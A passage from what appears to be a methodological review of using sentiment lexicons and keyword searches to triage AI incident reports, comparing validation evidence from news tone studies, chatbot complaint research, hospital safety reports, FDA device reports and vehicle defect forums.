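The clusters' most characteristic words fit this second explanation. The largest of the three clusters, on general AI and technology platforms, averaged +0.216, and its list includes "intelligence". The facial recognition cluster averaged +0.160, and its list includes "security". The self-driving cluster, the only one with a negative average (−0.077), has neither word in its list. It does have "safety", but also "crash", which may have outweighed it.

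News headlines about AI show a similar pattern. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, ran VADER on 7,989 of them and found that 6,486, or 81%, scored as positive or neutral. Many of these were about product launches, and their scores may have been correct. But Karanouh also read the headlines about jobs and rated one about an "artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as negative, while VADER had rated it positive. The only quoted word that might count as praise is "intelligence".

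Hutto and Gilbert's word list has more negative entries (about 4,200) than positive ones (about 3,300). But the effect of each word depends on how often it appears in the texts, so one common positive word can outweigh hundreds of rare negative ones.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides controlled evidence that VADER reacts to incidental vocabulary. A clinical psychologist wrote 192 short scenes that each evoke one of eight strong emotions without naming it, and a routine counterpart for each. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its counterpart, the fund has grown by 4%.

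VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. Scenes of rage, grief and loathing had slightly positive medians (+0.044, +0.058 and +0.070), while scenes of admiration and amazement had negative ones (−0.190 and −0.450). The most frequent listed words were ordinary ones such as "hand", "block" and "clean".

The scores carried some signal. According to Keeman's test statistic, an emotional scene scored lower than a randomly chosen routine one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. Some of the emotional scenes contained words like "died", which VADER counts. The scenes are invented, and their author deliberately left out emotional words, so they are harder for VADER than most news stories and closer to a company's flatly worded incident filing.

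The second explanation is therefore plausible but unproven for the OECD records. Because VADER's word list is public, a researcher could easily test it by removing the tags, setting the weights of the four words to zero, and scoring the records again. If the average fell below zero, the vocabulary of AI would be the main cause. If it barely changed, company quotations or other positive words would be more likely causes.

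A permanent fix would take more work. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* advises anyone who wants to add a word rigorously to have ten independent people rate it. But ten new people who saw "intelligence" on its own would probably rate it as positively as the first ten did. They would need to see the word in incident reports and rate how much harm it indicated, and those ratings would make a different lexicon, one for harm instead of sentiment.

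### The severity labels the team did not use

Each record that Raghupathi and colleagues collected also had a severity label, but they never compared these labels with the VADER or LIWC scores. Their study therefore contains no estimate of recall, precision or correlation with severity, although its data would have allowed a first attempt.

The labels came from a language-processing model that the OECD used until November 2024. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the model was trained on labelled examples of AI incidents. It used the sentence that mentioned the incident and the next two to assign one of four levels: death, serious but non-fatal physical injury, non-physical or very minor harm, and hazard. It assigned the right level in 76% of the test cases.

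A comparison with these labels would have been more informative than a comparison of topics, even though about a quarter of the labels were probably wrong and the scale puts a ruined reputation on the same level as a scratch. The team could have checked whether fatal self-driving incidents scored lower than hazards involving the same cars, which would have tested VADER within one topic and one vocabulary.

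The OECD uses VADER to measure the tone of AI news in general. It scores the first five sentences of each article and labels the article positive, neutral or negative, with cut-offs at −0.1 and 0.1. The OECD relied on the trained model for the severity of incidents, even though it already had these VADER scores.

Scoring only the first five sentences suits news, because reporters usually put the main facts first. It also limits the bias towards extreme scores in long texts. But those sentences will often include "artificial intelligence", so the problem with positive vocabulary would remain.

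### Complaints about a companion chatbot

User complaints are seldom as restrained as news reports, so a sentiment lexicon might work better on them. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied posts about Replika, an app whose customised chatbots many users regard as friends or partners. They analysed 14,081 Reddit posts and comments that matched their categories, out of about 158,000 from March 2017 to the end of 2020.

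The lexicon has 321 terms. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, expanded it from five starting terms, and a researcher reviewed and accepted the result. Four categories cover errors: functional faults (such as crashes), poor language, failure to understand context, and lost progress. A fifth covers intimacy, with terms such as "I love", "best friend" and "heartbroken".

The program searches for each term as a string of letters, even inside a longer word, so "lag" matches "flag" and "error" matches "terror". "ERP", which stands for erotic role play, matches "interpret" and "masterpiece". "ERP" is one of the ten most frequent terms in the study, with at least 456 matches, and nobody has counted how many are about role play.

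Vidler and Middleweek used VADER to score each sentence and then averaged the results for each post. All the category averages were above zero:

| Category | Mean VADER score |
|---|---|
| Functional errors | +0.035 |
| Lost progress | +0.067 |
| Lack of contextual understanding | +0.069 |
| Language errors | +0.074 |
| Intimacy language | +0.198 |

By the paper's own account, this order is wrong in one important place. The paper describes lost progress as arguably the most emotionally damaging error, because a reset could wipe out a relationship that a user had built over months or years. Yet posts about lost progress scored higher than posts about functional errors, many of which concerned crashes and failed logins. In December 2020 an update erased the history of many such relationships. The number of posts tripled, and the paper compares their language to that of bereavement. The average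 score fell, but only to +0.102, still higher than the average for any of the four kinds of error.

A likely reason is that people grieving for something also write about how much they loved it. Posts that contained both intimacy language and an error term averaged +0.080, while those with only an error term averaged +0.055. Vidler and Middleweek plausibly interpret this as a sign that users felt love and pain at the same time. But in triage, "love" can cancel out the words for pain, so the most attached users, who may have been hurt most, look slightly happier than the rest.

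Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, found something similar in reviews of Character AI, another chatbot app. They examined 53,927 one- and two-star reviews, whose writers were clearly dissatisfied. A different sentiment lexicon still scored some of these reviews as positive. Those reviews raised many of the same complaints as the others but used phrases like "used to love this" and "please fix". Words for anger and sadness were uncommon in the negative reviews as a whole.

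Concerns about trust and safety, which are potentially serious, were a main theme only among the reviews the lexicon scored as negative. But some reviewers warned of addiction or advised others to stop using the app, and Munira and Manikonda do not report how those reviews scored. Star ratings measure satisfaction, so a reviewer may give one star because of advertisements or because the app worsened their depression.

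Selecting posts by keyword can also create the pattern a study reports. About half of the Replika posts (7,032 of 14,081) contained intimacy language, but 6,056 of those contained no error term and were in the dataset because of the intimacy language. Among the roughly 8,000 posts with an error term, about 12% (976) contained intimacy language. Vidler and Middleweek nonetheless treat the one-half figure as strong evidence that people who report errors feel attached to their chatbots.

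Vidler and Middleweek also defined a "relational harm" score, which is the nearest thing in either study to a triage score. They designed it to bring the posts most relevant to their argument to the top, so that researchers could read them closely. A post scores zero unless it contains at least one intimacy term and one error term. Otherwise the score is

H = 0.4 × min(50I, 1) + 0.3 × min(50B, 1) + 0.3 × N

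where I is the number of intimacy terms divided by the number of words in the post, B is the same for error terms, and N is VADER's measure of how much of the text is negative, from 0 to 1. The first two parts reach their maximum at one matching term per 50 words.

Two invented posts show how this can go wrong. "I love the new update, no more errors" has eight words, including one intimacy term and two error terms ("new update" and "error"), so it gets the maximum for the first two parts and scores at least 0.70 out of 1, although the user is pleased. "My Replika was my only friend and now he's gone" scores zero because it has an intimacy term but no listed error term. Length also affects the score. A 100-word post with one term of each kind gets only 0.35 from the first two parts, half as much as a short post with the same two terms.

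The authors chose the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 themselves, giving intimacy the largest because it is the most important factor in their theory. They say they did not measure the lexicon's precision or recall, and recommend doing so on a human-coded sample. They also did not compare the relational harm score with anyone's rating of how badly a user had been hurt.

The researchers' reply to this kind of criticism is that they aimed to interpret how users talk about their chatbots, not to build a classifier. No agreed measure of human–AI intimacy exists, so they had no correct answers to test against. They also treated the software's output as indicative, and people decided the final themes after discussion. This is a reasonable defence for a study of what users care about, because a researcher who reads a post will notice that "no more errors" is good news.

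The defence is weaker for the numbers, which came directly from the keyword matches and VADER. Human judgement also can't correct for posts that nobody reads. If researchers read from the top of the relational harm ranking, they can discard the pleased user's post within seconds, but they may never reach the post about the lost friend. An incident office that used a similar score would have the same problem.

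## How well do dictionaries match human judgement in social science?

Neither of the AI studies compared its lexicon scores with people's ratings of the same texts. Social scientists have made that comparison, using human coders, for news, parliamentary speeches and social media posts. Most wanted to measure tone, meaning how positive or negative a text is.

### Dutch economic news

Economic news should suit a word list, because nearly everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad and journalists use little slang. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) tested several lexicons on such news. Twenty-two student coders judged whether each of 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles presented the economy as doing well or badly. The texts came from Dutch newspapers and news sites and were published between February and July 2015.

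The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and uses the same scale. Content analysts usually require an alpha of at least 0.80, but accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Alpha among the coders was 0.80 on headlines and 0.69 on full articles.

The researchers used five of the lexicons off the shelf, applying them unchanged to a kind of text they were not built for. One was the Dutch version of LIWC. SentiStrength's developers tested it on social media comments, and Pattern's developers took its words from online book reviews. Polyglot extends English sentiment words to other languages through translations and synonyms. DANEW contains 4,300 Dutch words that students rated without context. The other two lists were specific to economic news. One had 65 words expressing hope or fear, such as "recovery" and "panic", and the other had a single word,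 "recession".

| Method | Agreement with coders, headlines | Agreement with coders, full articles |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 65 hope and fear words | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| "Recession" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average of four off-the-shelf tools | 0.30 | 0.32 |

None of the methods came close to 0.667. The tools also agreed poorly with each other. The best-matched pair reached only 0.36, and the scores from SentiStrength and Pattern were almost unrelated. On full articles, the 65-word list did about as well as Polyglot and better than three lexicons with far more words. Boukes and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary picks up noise in long texts. The lexicons scored every sentence, while a coder could base a rating on the one sentence about the economy.

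A lexicon with a low alpha can still rank headlines usefully, so its errors on negative headlines are more relevant to triage. LIWC labelled 471 headlines as negative, and the coders agreed about 62% of them, or roughly 292. A random 471 headlines would have included about 155 negative ones, so LIWC found nearly twice as many as chance would have. This supports the argument that a rough ranking is better than none. But the coders had marked 1,524 headlines as negative, so LIWC missed four out of five. Polyglot found more of them (37%), but about half of its negative labels were wrong. The coders rated two of the six headlines containing "recession" as negative.

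Van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, also used Dutch economic headlines, and compared more methods. Trained coders and online crowd workers performed best. Machine learning, especially with neural networks, did much better than the lexicons but worse than people. None of the lexicons came close to acceptable performance. The data set contains 6,322 headlines, each labelled negative, neutral or positive, according to its documentation page, *ecosent*.

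The two Dutch studies share an author, a language and a subject, so they aren't independent evidence, but results elsewhere are similar. *ESG Sentiment Analysis* (2024), citing van Atteveldt and colleagues, reports that many studies have found alphas below 0.4 for lexicons. In English, where lexicons have been developed and tested more, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) found an average F1 of 0.50 when lexicons classified single tweets from a standard test set.

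### Thirty-seven scores for one newspaper

If lexicons disagree this much, a study's conclusion may depend on which one the researcher picks. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, using all of the about 2.2 million articles that the *New York Times* published between June 1980 and January 2006. They scored each article with eight well-known lexicons, several of which have more than one category, for a total of 37 scores per article.

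Scores that should have measured the same thing barely correlated, with a median correlation of 0.07 between pairs of positive scores and 0.10 between pairs of negative ones. Yet one lexicon's counts of positive and negative words correlated with each other at 0.85, because long articles contain more words of every kind. The two counts correlated with article length at 0.92 and 0.87. The main factor that the 37 scores had in common was also almost the same as article length (a correlation of 0.93, ignoring the sign).

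They then tested whether unusually positive or negative news helped to predict unusually high or low approval ratings for the US president. They ran the test separately for each of the 37 scores to show how easily a researcher could get a significant result by trying many scores. Nine scores were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. Article length was also significant, though it has no obvious connection with tone. Six of the nine scores were not adjusted for length, and only one of those six remained significant when the researchers divided them by length.

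That one came from a lexicon of moral vocabulary and counted words about harm, such as "war", "suffering" and "attack". Chan and colleagues doubt that it measured tone at all. They think it measured how much the newspaper wrote about armed conflict, and other research has found that conflicts affect presidential approval.

An incident office would be shopping around in the same way if it tried several lexicons and kept the one whose ranking looked best. That lexicon might suit only the reports it was tried on, so the office would need to test it again on reports it had not used to make the choice.

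### When a word means something else

The best-known mismatch between a lexicon and its texts comes from finance. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied a general Harvard list of negative words to the annual reports of American companies. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative usually aren't negative in finance, including "tax", "cost" and "liability", which are ordinary accounting terms. They therefore compiled a separate list for financial text.

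The replacement improved on the general list but did not solve the problem completely. *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* (2017) used company disclosures to estimate how readers responded to individual words. Finance lexicons matched these estimates better than psychological ones did, but only 20 of the words it identified also appeared in Loughran and McDonald's list. *Words Matter* (2025) notes that earlier research had successfully linked even the general list's word counts to economic outcomes, so a lexicon can misread many words and still detect a broad movement in the news.

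Programmers also use negative-sounding words for routine events, as when they "kill" a process or report a "fatal error". Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *On Negative Results When Using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research*, compared sentiment tools on text written by developers. The tools often disagreed with human ratings and with one another. When the researchers repeated two published studies with a different tool, they could not confirm the original results.

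AI incident reports mix computing terms with words for injury. In machine learning, "data poisoning" means tampering with the examples a model learns from, and an "adversarial attack" may be a laboratory test that harms nobody. A general lexicon that lists "poisoning" and "attack" would score a report about either as if someone had been physically hurt.

Automated text can produce the same kind of error on a larger scale. *The Emotional Timeline of September 11, 2001* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2010) used LIWC to analyse messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on the day of the attacks. Anger words seemed to become steadily more common as the day went on. *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* (Pury, 2011) found that a computer had sent thousands of nearly identical messages asking someone to reboot a machine. Each contained the word "critical", which LIWC counted as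 anger. Without those messages, the apparent rise in anger disappeared.

Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring messages would probably have revealed the mistake. Incident feeds could produce similar errors. Many news sites, for example, add a helpline notice to any story that mentions suicide. The notice might put "suicide" and "crisis" into a story about a chatbot's new safety feature, and a lexicon would score those words as if they described an event.

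### Lists made for their own texts

Lexicons match human judgement better on the kinds of text they were built for. Chan and colleagues cite Haselmayer and Jenny's German lexicon, built for political language in Austria, as one whose developers found very strong agreement with human judgement in its intended use. Online workers rated about 13,000 sentences from press releases, parliamentary debates and news reports on a scale from 0 (not negative) to 4 (very strongly negative), with ten workers for each sentence. A word's weight is the average rating of the sentences that contained it. The weights therefore reflect how politicians and journalists use each word, unlike VADER's, which come from ratings of words in isolation. The final list has about 5,000 words, and the ratings cost about €2,000.

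The developers tested their list on 200 sentences that they had also rated themselves. Its scores correlated with their ratings at 0.65 when they left out 32 sentences that contained no listed word, and at 0.60 when they counted those sentences as not negative. LIWC's correlation with coders on Dutch headlines was only 0.26. Two general German lexicons, both translated from English, had almost no correlation with the developers' ratings of the same 200 sentences, so most of the list's advantage over LIWC seems to come from the list itself rather than from easier material. The average rating of ten lay coders had a higher correlation, at 0.82.

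Each sentence gets the weight of its most negative word, which the developers found worked better than averaging all the listed words. This rule also matters for triage because the bland words in a long sentence do not lower the score it gets from "died". The list still missed criticism that used no negative words, such as a politician's remark that "politics for women is different".

Young and Soroka developed Lexicoder for English-language political news and checked it against news articles that people had coded. It recognises negated phrases such as "not good", and a separate script removes misleading expressions such as "good bye". Chan and colleagues considered it the most thoroughly developed of the eight lexicons they used. Scores from the version that adjusts for length had almost no correlation with article length (0.01), so that version avoided the main artefact in their data. However,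 they had no human ratings of those articles, so they could not say how accurate it was.

In economics, Barbaglia and colleagues took a similar approach in *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text* (2024). Their Economic Lexicon scores each word based on how people rated it in an economic context and leaves out highly ambiguous words.

A specialised list can still be too short. *ESG Sentiment Analysis* notes that some tailored lexicons are precise but miss many cases. The Dutch study's list of hope and fear words is an extreme example. It found only 4% of the negative headlines, although it was right 62% of the time when it labelled a headline negative, the same rate as LIWC. It did much better on full articles, which give a short list more chances to find a match. Many incident records are little more than a headline and a short summary, so a short list would probably miss many cases there too.

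### Why averages can work when single scores don't

Most researchers who use lexicons on news want to know whether coverage became more negative from one week to the next, rather than the tone of any particular article. Some lexicons are better at that. In the study by Boukes and colleagues, LIWC's correlation with the coders on full articles was 0.37 for single articles, 0.53 for daily averages and 0.59 for weekly averages. The correlation for the list of hope and fear words rose from 0.26 for single articles to 0.63 for weekly averages. Pattern's stayed near 0.1 throughout, and DANEW's fell from 0.18 to −0.15. The data covered only 22 weeks, so a weekly correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

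A simple model shows when averaging helps. Suppose each article's score is its true tone plus a random error. Let B be the variance in true tone that all articles from the same week share, W the variance that is particular to each article, and E the variance of the error. For averages of n articles, the correlation between score and true tone is

r = √[(B + W/n) / (B + W/n + E/n)]

With B = 0.1, W = 0.9 and E = 6, the correlation is 0.38 for a single article, close to LIWC's result, and 0.73 for averages of 60 articles. Averaging largely cancels out the errors in different articles but keeps the mood that the week's articles share.

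Averaging helps only if the articles in a week share a common mood. If they had nothing in common (B = 0, W = 1), the correlation would stay at 0.38 however many articles the researcher averaged, because the true differences between weeks would shrink as fast as the errors. The errors must also be independent. The pager messages contained the same error thousands of times, so a larger sample did not remove it.

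*Validating a sentiment dictionary for German political language* (Rauh, 2018) shows that a dictionary can score sentences well on average but poorly one by one. Rauh merged two general German lexicons, removed terms that are ambiguous in politics and improved the handling of negation. Three students then rated 1,500 sentences from speeches in the German parliament. The dictionary's average score rose as expected from the sentences all three students called negative to those all three called positive. The positive groups were clearly distinct from the neutral group, but the "rather negative" group, on which two of the three students agreed, was not reliably different from either the neutral or the clearly negative group.

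The scores of single sentences were much less accurate. With the cut-offs that Rauh chose, the improved lexicon called 78% of the sentences neutral, compared with 36% to 53% for the three students. Much of the excess arises because a sentence with no listed words scores zero, whatever its meaning. Rauh estimated that any given word has about a 6% chance of being in a large German lexicon, so an average sentence of 19 words has about a 31% chance (0.94¹⁹) of containing no listed word. The lexicon also gave positive scores to some sentences that all three students had called negative, such as "Beruhigen Sie sich ein bisschen" ("Calm down a little"), which is usually a rebuke when one politician says it to another.

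All three students agreed on fewer than 60% of the sentences, and their alpha was 0.68, so some of the lexicon's apparent errors may be the students' own. But their errors can't explain the shared neutrality bias, since each student saw sentiment in far more sentences than the lexicon did.

Triage ranks individual reports, so errors that cancel out in an average still matter. If an office overrates a trivial complaint and underrates a fatal accident, the average can be correct, but the accident report is still at the back of the queue. Suppose that scores and true tone both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.37, as LIWC's scores did with the coders' ratings of single articles. Someone who read the most negative-scoring tenth of the articles would miss about three-quarters of the truly most negative tenth, compared with nine-tenths if they had picked articles at random.

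A lexicon could therefore be accurate enough to track the tone of AI coverage from month to month but too inaccurate to choose which report to open. A published correlation for weekly or monthly averages is not evidence that the lexicon can choose between individual reports.

### Embeddings and language models

Newer methods take the context of words into account. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026) compared lexicons with FinBERT, a language model further trained on financial text. FinBERT labels each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers combined these labels into a score for each article. They then compared the scores with ratings of 588 financial news articles by 444 paid participants. FinBERT's scores matched the ratings more closely than the lexicon scores did, and were substantially better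 at separating positive, neutral and negative articles.

One of its competitors was the Economic Lexicon, so a list from the wrong field can't explain the result. Context is a more likely reason. "Lower inflation" is usually good news and "lower growth" is bad news, but a list of single words scores "lower" the same way in both. The same problem would arise with "fewer injuries" and "fewer safeguards" in an incident report.

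Participants in the human benchmark earned more if their ratings fell within one point of the consensus. This discourages careless answers, but it also rewards guessing what other people will say, which could strengthen any bias the raters share.

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) scored texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The study drew a line between the average embedding of statements such as "I felt happy" and the average embedding of statements such as "I felt depressed". A text's score is the position of its embedding along that line. The method needs no labelled examples and, like a lexicon, lets the user see and change the statements that define the scale.

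The researchers tested the method on 145 people who described their mood over the previous two weeks and filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. When people answered in single words or short phrases, the method's scores correlated with their questionnaire scores at up to 0.87 for depression and 0.75 for worry. These were the best results from several versions of the method, so typical correlations were lower. Correlations were weaker for paragraph-length answers but improved when the researchers scored each sentence separately. The method did better than VADER on longer answers.

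This study is unusual because its benchmark was the severity of participants' symptoms rather than the tone of a text. But the participants were answering a direct question about their depression or worry, whereas the writer of an incident report usually has another purpose and may leave out how badly anyone was hurt.

*A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts* (Macanovic and Przepiorka, 2024) compared methods on online posts that people had coded for motives, moral norms, emotions and hateful attitudes. Language models with extra training on the coded posts did best on all four tasks, although simpler methods sometimes came close. The lexicons were good at finding rare categories but raised too many false alarms. In the Dutch headlines, by contrast, LIWC mainly erred by missing cases. An office therefore can't know in advance which kind of error a lexicon will make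 on its own reports.

Macanovic and Przepiorka also gave GPT-4 short written instructions and no coded examples. It did well, but not as well as the models with extra training. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models can probably do better with instructions alone.

### From tone to severity

Neither the Dutch coders nor the German students rated how much harm anyone had suffered. The alpha of 0.35 for tone is therefore not an estimate of how well a lexicon would measure severity. Agreement on severity could be higher or lower.

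Even a perfect measure of tone would rank a furious review of an outage above a flatly worded report of a death, so a more accurate measure would not solve the problem. The same is true of FinBERT or any other language model used to measure tone.

A lexicon for severity would need words for events and their consequences. Harm words such as "war" and "attack" were a poor measure of tone in the New York Times study because they describe what happened, whatever the writer's mood. That could be an advantage in measuring severity. A list of such words would still have the same trouble as a tone list with negation, long articles, repeated notices and technical meanings.

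Haselmayer and Jenny's procedure could supply harm weights for such a lexicon for a few thousand euros, if prices are similar. Testing the lexicon's scores for single reports against careful severity ratings would be harder.

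## Have keywords worked for triage in medicine, product safety and legal search?

Hospitals can readily run that harder test because their staff already grade incident reports one by one. Product regulators and lawyers have also spent decades searching large collections of free text for the few most important documents. Their results bear directly on triage because researchers counted how many of those documents a word search found and, in some studies, how many it missed.

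### Extreme-risk reports in Australian hospitals

Hospital staff write short accounts of events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. The United Kingdom's national system received 492,526 of these reports in one quarter of 2015 (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017, *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*). Australian hospitals grade theirs with a Severity Assessment Code, which runs from 1 (extreme risk) to 4 (low risk). The code combines the consequences of an incident with how likely it is to happen again, so it reflects risk as well as severity.

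Ong, Magrabi and Coiera (2012), in *Automated identification of extreme-risk events in clinical incident reports*, trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, to identify extreme-risk reports. On 120 reports of many kinds, the best classifier had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.88. On 166 reports all about mistaken patient identity, recall was 0.94 and precision 0.99. These figures apply to test sets in which half of the reports were extreme-risk, whereas fewer than one in 100 are extreme-risk in a real hospital queue.

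Wang and colleagues tested a similar method on realistic queues. Their program recorded only which words appeared in a report, ignoring their order and how often they occurred. It learned which words went with each grade from 290 reports per grade. The program resembled a lexicon with learned weights, but it could also learn from combinations of words, which a plain weighted list cannot do. The researchers then ran it on 4,837 other reports from the same system and 5,950 from a separate system at a teaching hospital. They compared its results with grades that staff had assigned and trained local managers had checked.

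| Grade | Same system: reports | Recall | Precision | Other hospital: reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extreme) | 25 | 84% | 11% | 23 | 83% | 7% |
| 2 (high) | 95 | 43% | 7% | 105 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 (medium) | 2,198 | 36% | 52% | 2,609 | 47% | 50% |
| 4 (low) | 2,519 | 62% | 61% | 3,213 | 58% | 62% |

The program's precision for extreme-risk reports fell from 92% on a test set with equal numbers of each grade to 11% on a realistic set, mainly because the share of extreme-risk reports fell from a quarter to 0.5%. The program was only slightly less accurate on the realistic set, with its false-alarm rate rising from about 2% to 3.5%.

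The result is good for triage. The program flagged about 188 of the 4,837 reports, including 21 of the 25 extreme-risk ones. A random sample of 188 reports would contain one extreme-risk report on average. The state that supplied the data received 137,522 reports in 2011, so at the same rate its safety staff would have had about 100 flagged reports to read each week.

The program missed 54 of the 95 high-risk (grade 2) reports in the first queue and 88 of the 105 in the second, mostly misclassifying them as medium-risk (grade 3). Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. Each grade contains many kinds of incident, from falls to medication errors, so few words are specific to any one grade. People also struggle to tell grades 2 and 3 apart, because the consequences that define them overlap.

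Most of the false alarms for extreme risk (70% in one queue and 85% in the other) were near misses or incidents with minor consequences. The program flagged them because of words describing what could have happened. It also flagged a report about a problem with a death certificate, and reports that mentioned the police because a patient had failed to return from leave. When the researchers checked the errors, they found 18 deaths that people had failed to grade as extreme-risk, so some of the program's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

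The study probably overstates how well the method would work for triage, because the program read everything written in a report, including actions taken and the findings of any investigation. Those parts are often still blank when a report arrives, which is when triage has to happen.

Grouping words that mean the same thing might improve triage. Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2020), in *Can Unified Medical Language System–based semantic representation improve automated identification*, replaced words with concepts from a large medical thesaurus, which links the different names for a condition or procedure. For extreme-risk reports, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.26 in the first queue and from 0.13 to 0.51 in the second, which came from the other hospital. For high-risk reports, it fell from 0.12 to 0.08 in the first queue and stayed at 0.12 in the second. On the balanced test set, F1 for high-risk reports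 rose from 0.49 to 0.70, so testing only on that set would have suggested an improvement that did not appear in the real queues.

### Deaths filed under other headings

When a medical device fails in the United States, the manufacturer or hospital that reports it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA manually reviews every report labelled as a death but lacks the capacity to review most others, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. MD+DI (2016), a trade publication, cited an official finding from 2010 that the agency's system randomly chose one in ten malfunction reports for review. The FDA replied that it does not rely on the label alone to decide what to read first.

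In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) looked for deaths that had not been labelled as deaths. Their program searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient died" and "patient expired", and found at least one term in 290,141 reports. Reporters had labelled 151,145 of these as deaths, which left about 139,000 in other categories or with no label. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports without the death label, along with selected reports for 62 of the terms. They estimated that the patient had died in 23% of the matching reports outside the death category, or about 31,550 cases, which is 17% of all deaths among the matching reports.

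Finding deaths is about as easy a task as keywords could be given, because a death either happened or didn't, and people who write about medical devices use a limited set of phrases for it. Even so, about three-quarters of the matches outside the death category were false alarms, so someone would have to read between four and five matching reports to find each misfiled death. That effort is reasonable for finding a death, but an office might not consider it worthwhile for finding a minor injury.

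The study's abstract gives no figure for recall. A search for "died" and "expired" would miss a death reported as "could not be resuscitated". Researchers could partly check recall by counting how many of the reports already labelled as deaths contain none of the search terms. This would probably overestimate recall, because a reporter who avoids the label "death" may avoid the word as well. In that case, the true share of misfiled deaths is above 17%.

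A death mentioned in a report also may not be the device's fault. The FDA requires the death label only if the device may have caused or contributed to the death, or if the cause is unknown, so some of the 31,550 reports may be labeled correctly. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) shows the opposite mistake in reports about devices that use AI. Only two of roughly 950 reports had the death label. Both concerned users of the same blood glucose monitor, and according to the reports, neither death was related to the device. A keyword search would have put both near the top of the queue because it can detect a death but not its cause.

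Reporters had labelled 91% of those AI device reports as malfunctions. An office that sorted them by label would still have to decide which malfunction reports to read first. Searching the text could help if the descriptions of harm were more informative than the labels.

### Smoke words for cars and cribs

Car owners discuss faults on internet forums, often without complaining to the manufacturer or a regulator. In *Vehicle defect discovery from social media*, Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues (2012) took 1,500 threads from each of three forums, for Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet owners, choosing those that most often mentioned parts with a record of defects. Automotive engineering students then sorted the threads into safety defects, which could lead to serious injury or death, performance defects, such as a broken radio, and threads about no defect. Two of the students rated all the Honda and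 Toyota threads. After they settled on a written protocol, their agreement on the three categories, measured by kappa, was 0.90.

General sentiment words did not help find the safety defects. Threads about safety defects contained 26.7 negative words per thousand, compared with 27.6 in other threads, and slightly more positive words (32.6 against 29.7). On a list of negative words from finance, the rates were 29.1 per thousand in the safety threads and 38.3 in the others. An office that started with the threads containing the most negative words would have reached the safety defects a little later than one that picked threads at random.

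Abrahams and colleagues found that owners were often just as negative about faults that put nobody in danger, such as failed air conditioning. Some dangerous faults prompted very plain posts, such as one saying that the speedometer was stuck at zero. The word list also counted "light" as positive, so a post about a brake light that would not come on had six positive words and two negative ones. "Intelligence" and "security" may cause the same problem in AI incident reports.

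The team then built a word list from the labelled threads. For each word, they divided its frequency in threads about safety defects by its frequency in other threads. They kept the words with a high ratio for both Honda and Toyota, so that the list would not depend on one brand, and called them "smoke words". Threads about safety defects contained 78 smoke words per thousand words, compared with 55 in other threads. The team made a second list in the same way for defects of any kind.

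The Chevrolet threads were the real test, because the words came from the Honda and Toyota threads and were likely to score well there. The researchers measured the association between words and defects with a chi-squared statistic, which rises with both the strength of the association and the number of threads. The safety list scored 380 on the Honda and Toyota threads and 111 on the Chevrolet threads. There were half as many Chevrolet threads, so an equally strong association would have scored about 190. The list for defects of any kind fell from 708 to 55, compared with about 354 for an equally strong association. Both lists still worked on a new brand, but the association weakened much less for the safety list, which covered a narrower outcome.

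Abrahams and colleagues do not report recall or precision, although their formula gives a hint. It turns x, the number of safety smoke words per thousand, into the probability that a thread describes a safety defect:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.99 − 0.04x))

(The published version has a plus sign before 0.04, which must be a misprint, because it would mean that more smoke words make a defect less likely.) The paper predicts a safety defect when p is above 0.5, which requires about 100 smoke words per thousand. The average thread about a safety defect had only 78, so the program would probably miss more than half the safety defects at that cut-off. Ranking threads by x would avoid the problem, since staff could read down the list for as long as they had time.

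Later work on other products also found an advantage for learned terms, but results for sentiment were mixed. Abrahams, Fan and colleagues, in *An Integrated Text Analytic Framework for Product Defect Discovery*, again found that distinctive terms were strong signs of a defect and that sentiment was not. *Social media analytics for quality surveillance and safety hazard detection in baby cribs* found that sentiment was useful in crib reviews, but smoke terms still improved precision by 59% and recall by 60% over the best sentiment method. These gains are relative, so a recall of 0.50, for example, would have become 0.80.

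Sentiment worked for crib reviews but not for car forums, possibly because people who review a crib are usually judging it, while a car owner on a forum may only want to know which fuse to check. User complaints about chatbots are more like the crib reviews, and news stories about AI don't resemble either source.

### What the lawyers thought they had found

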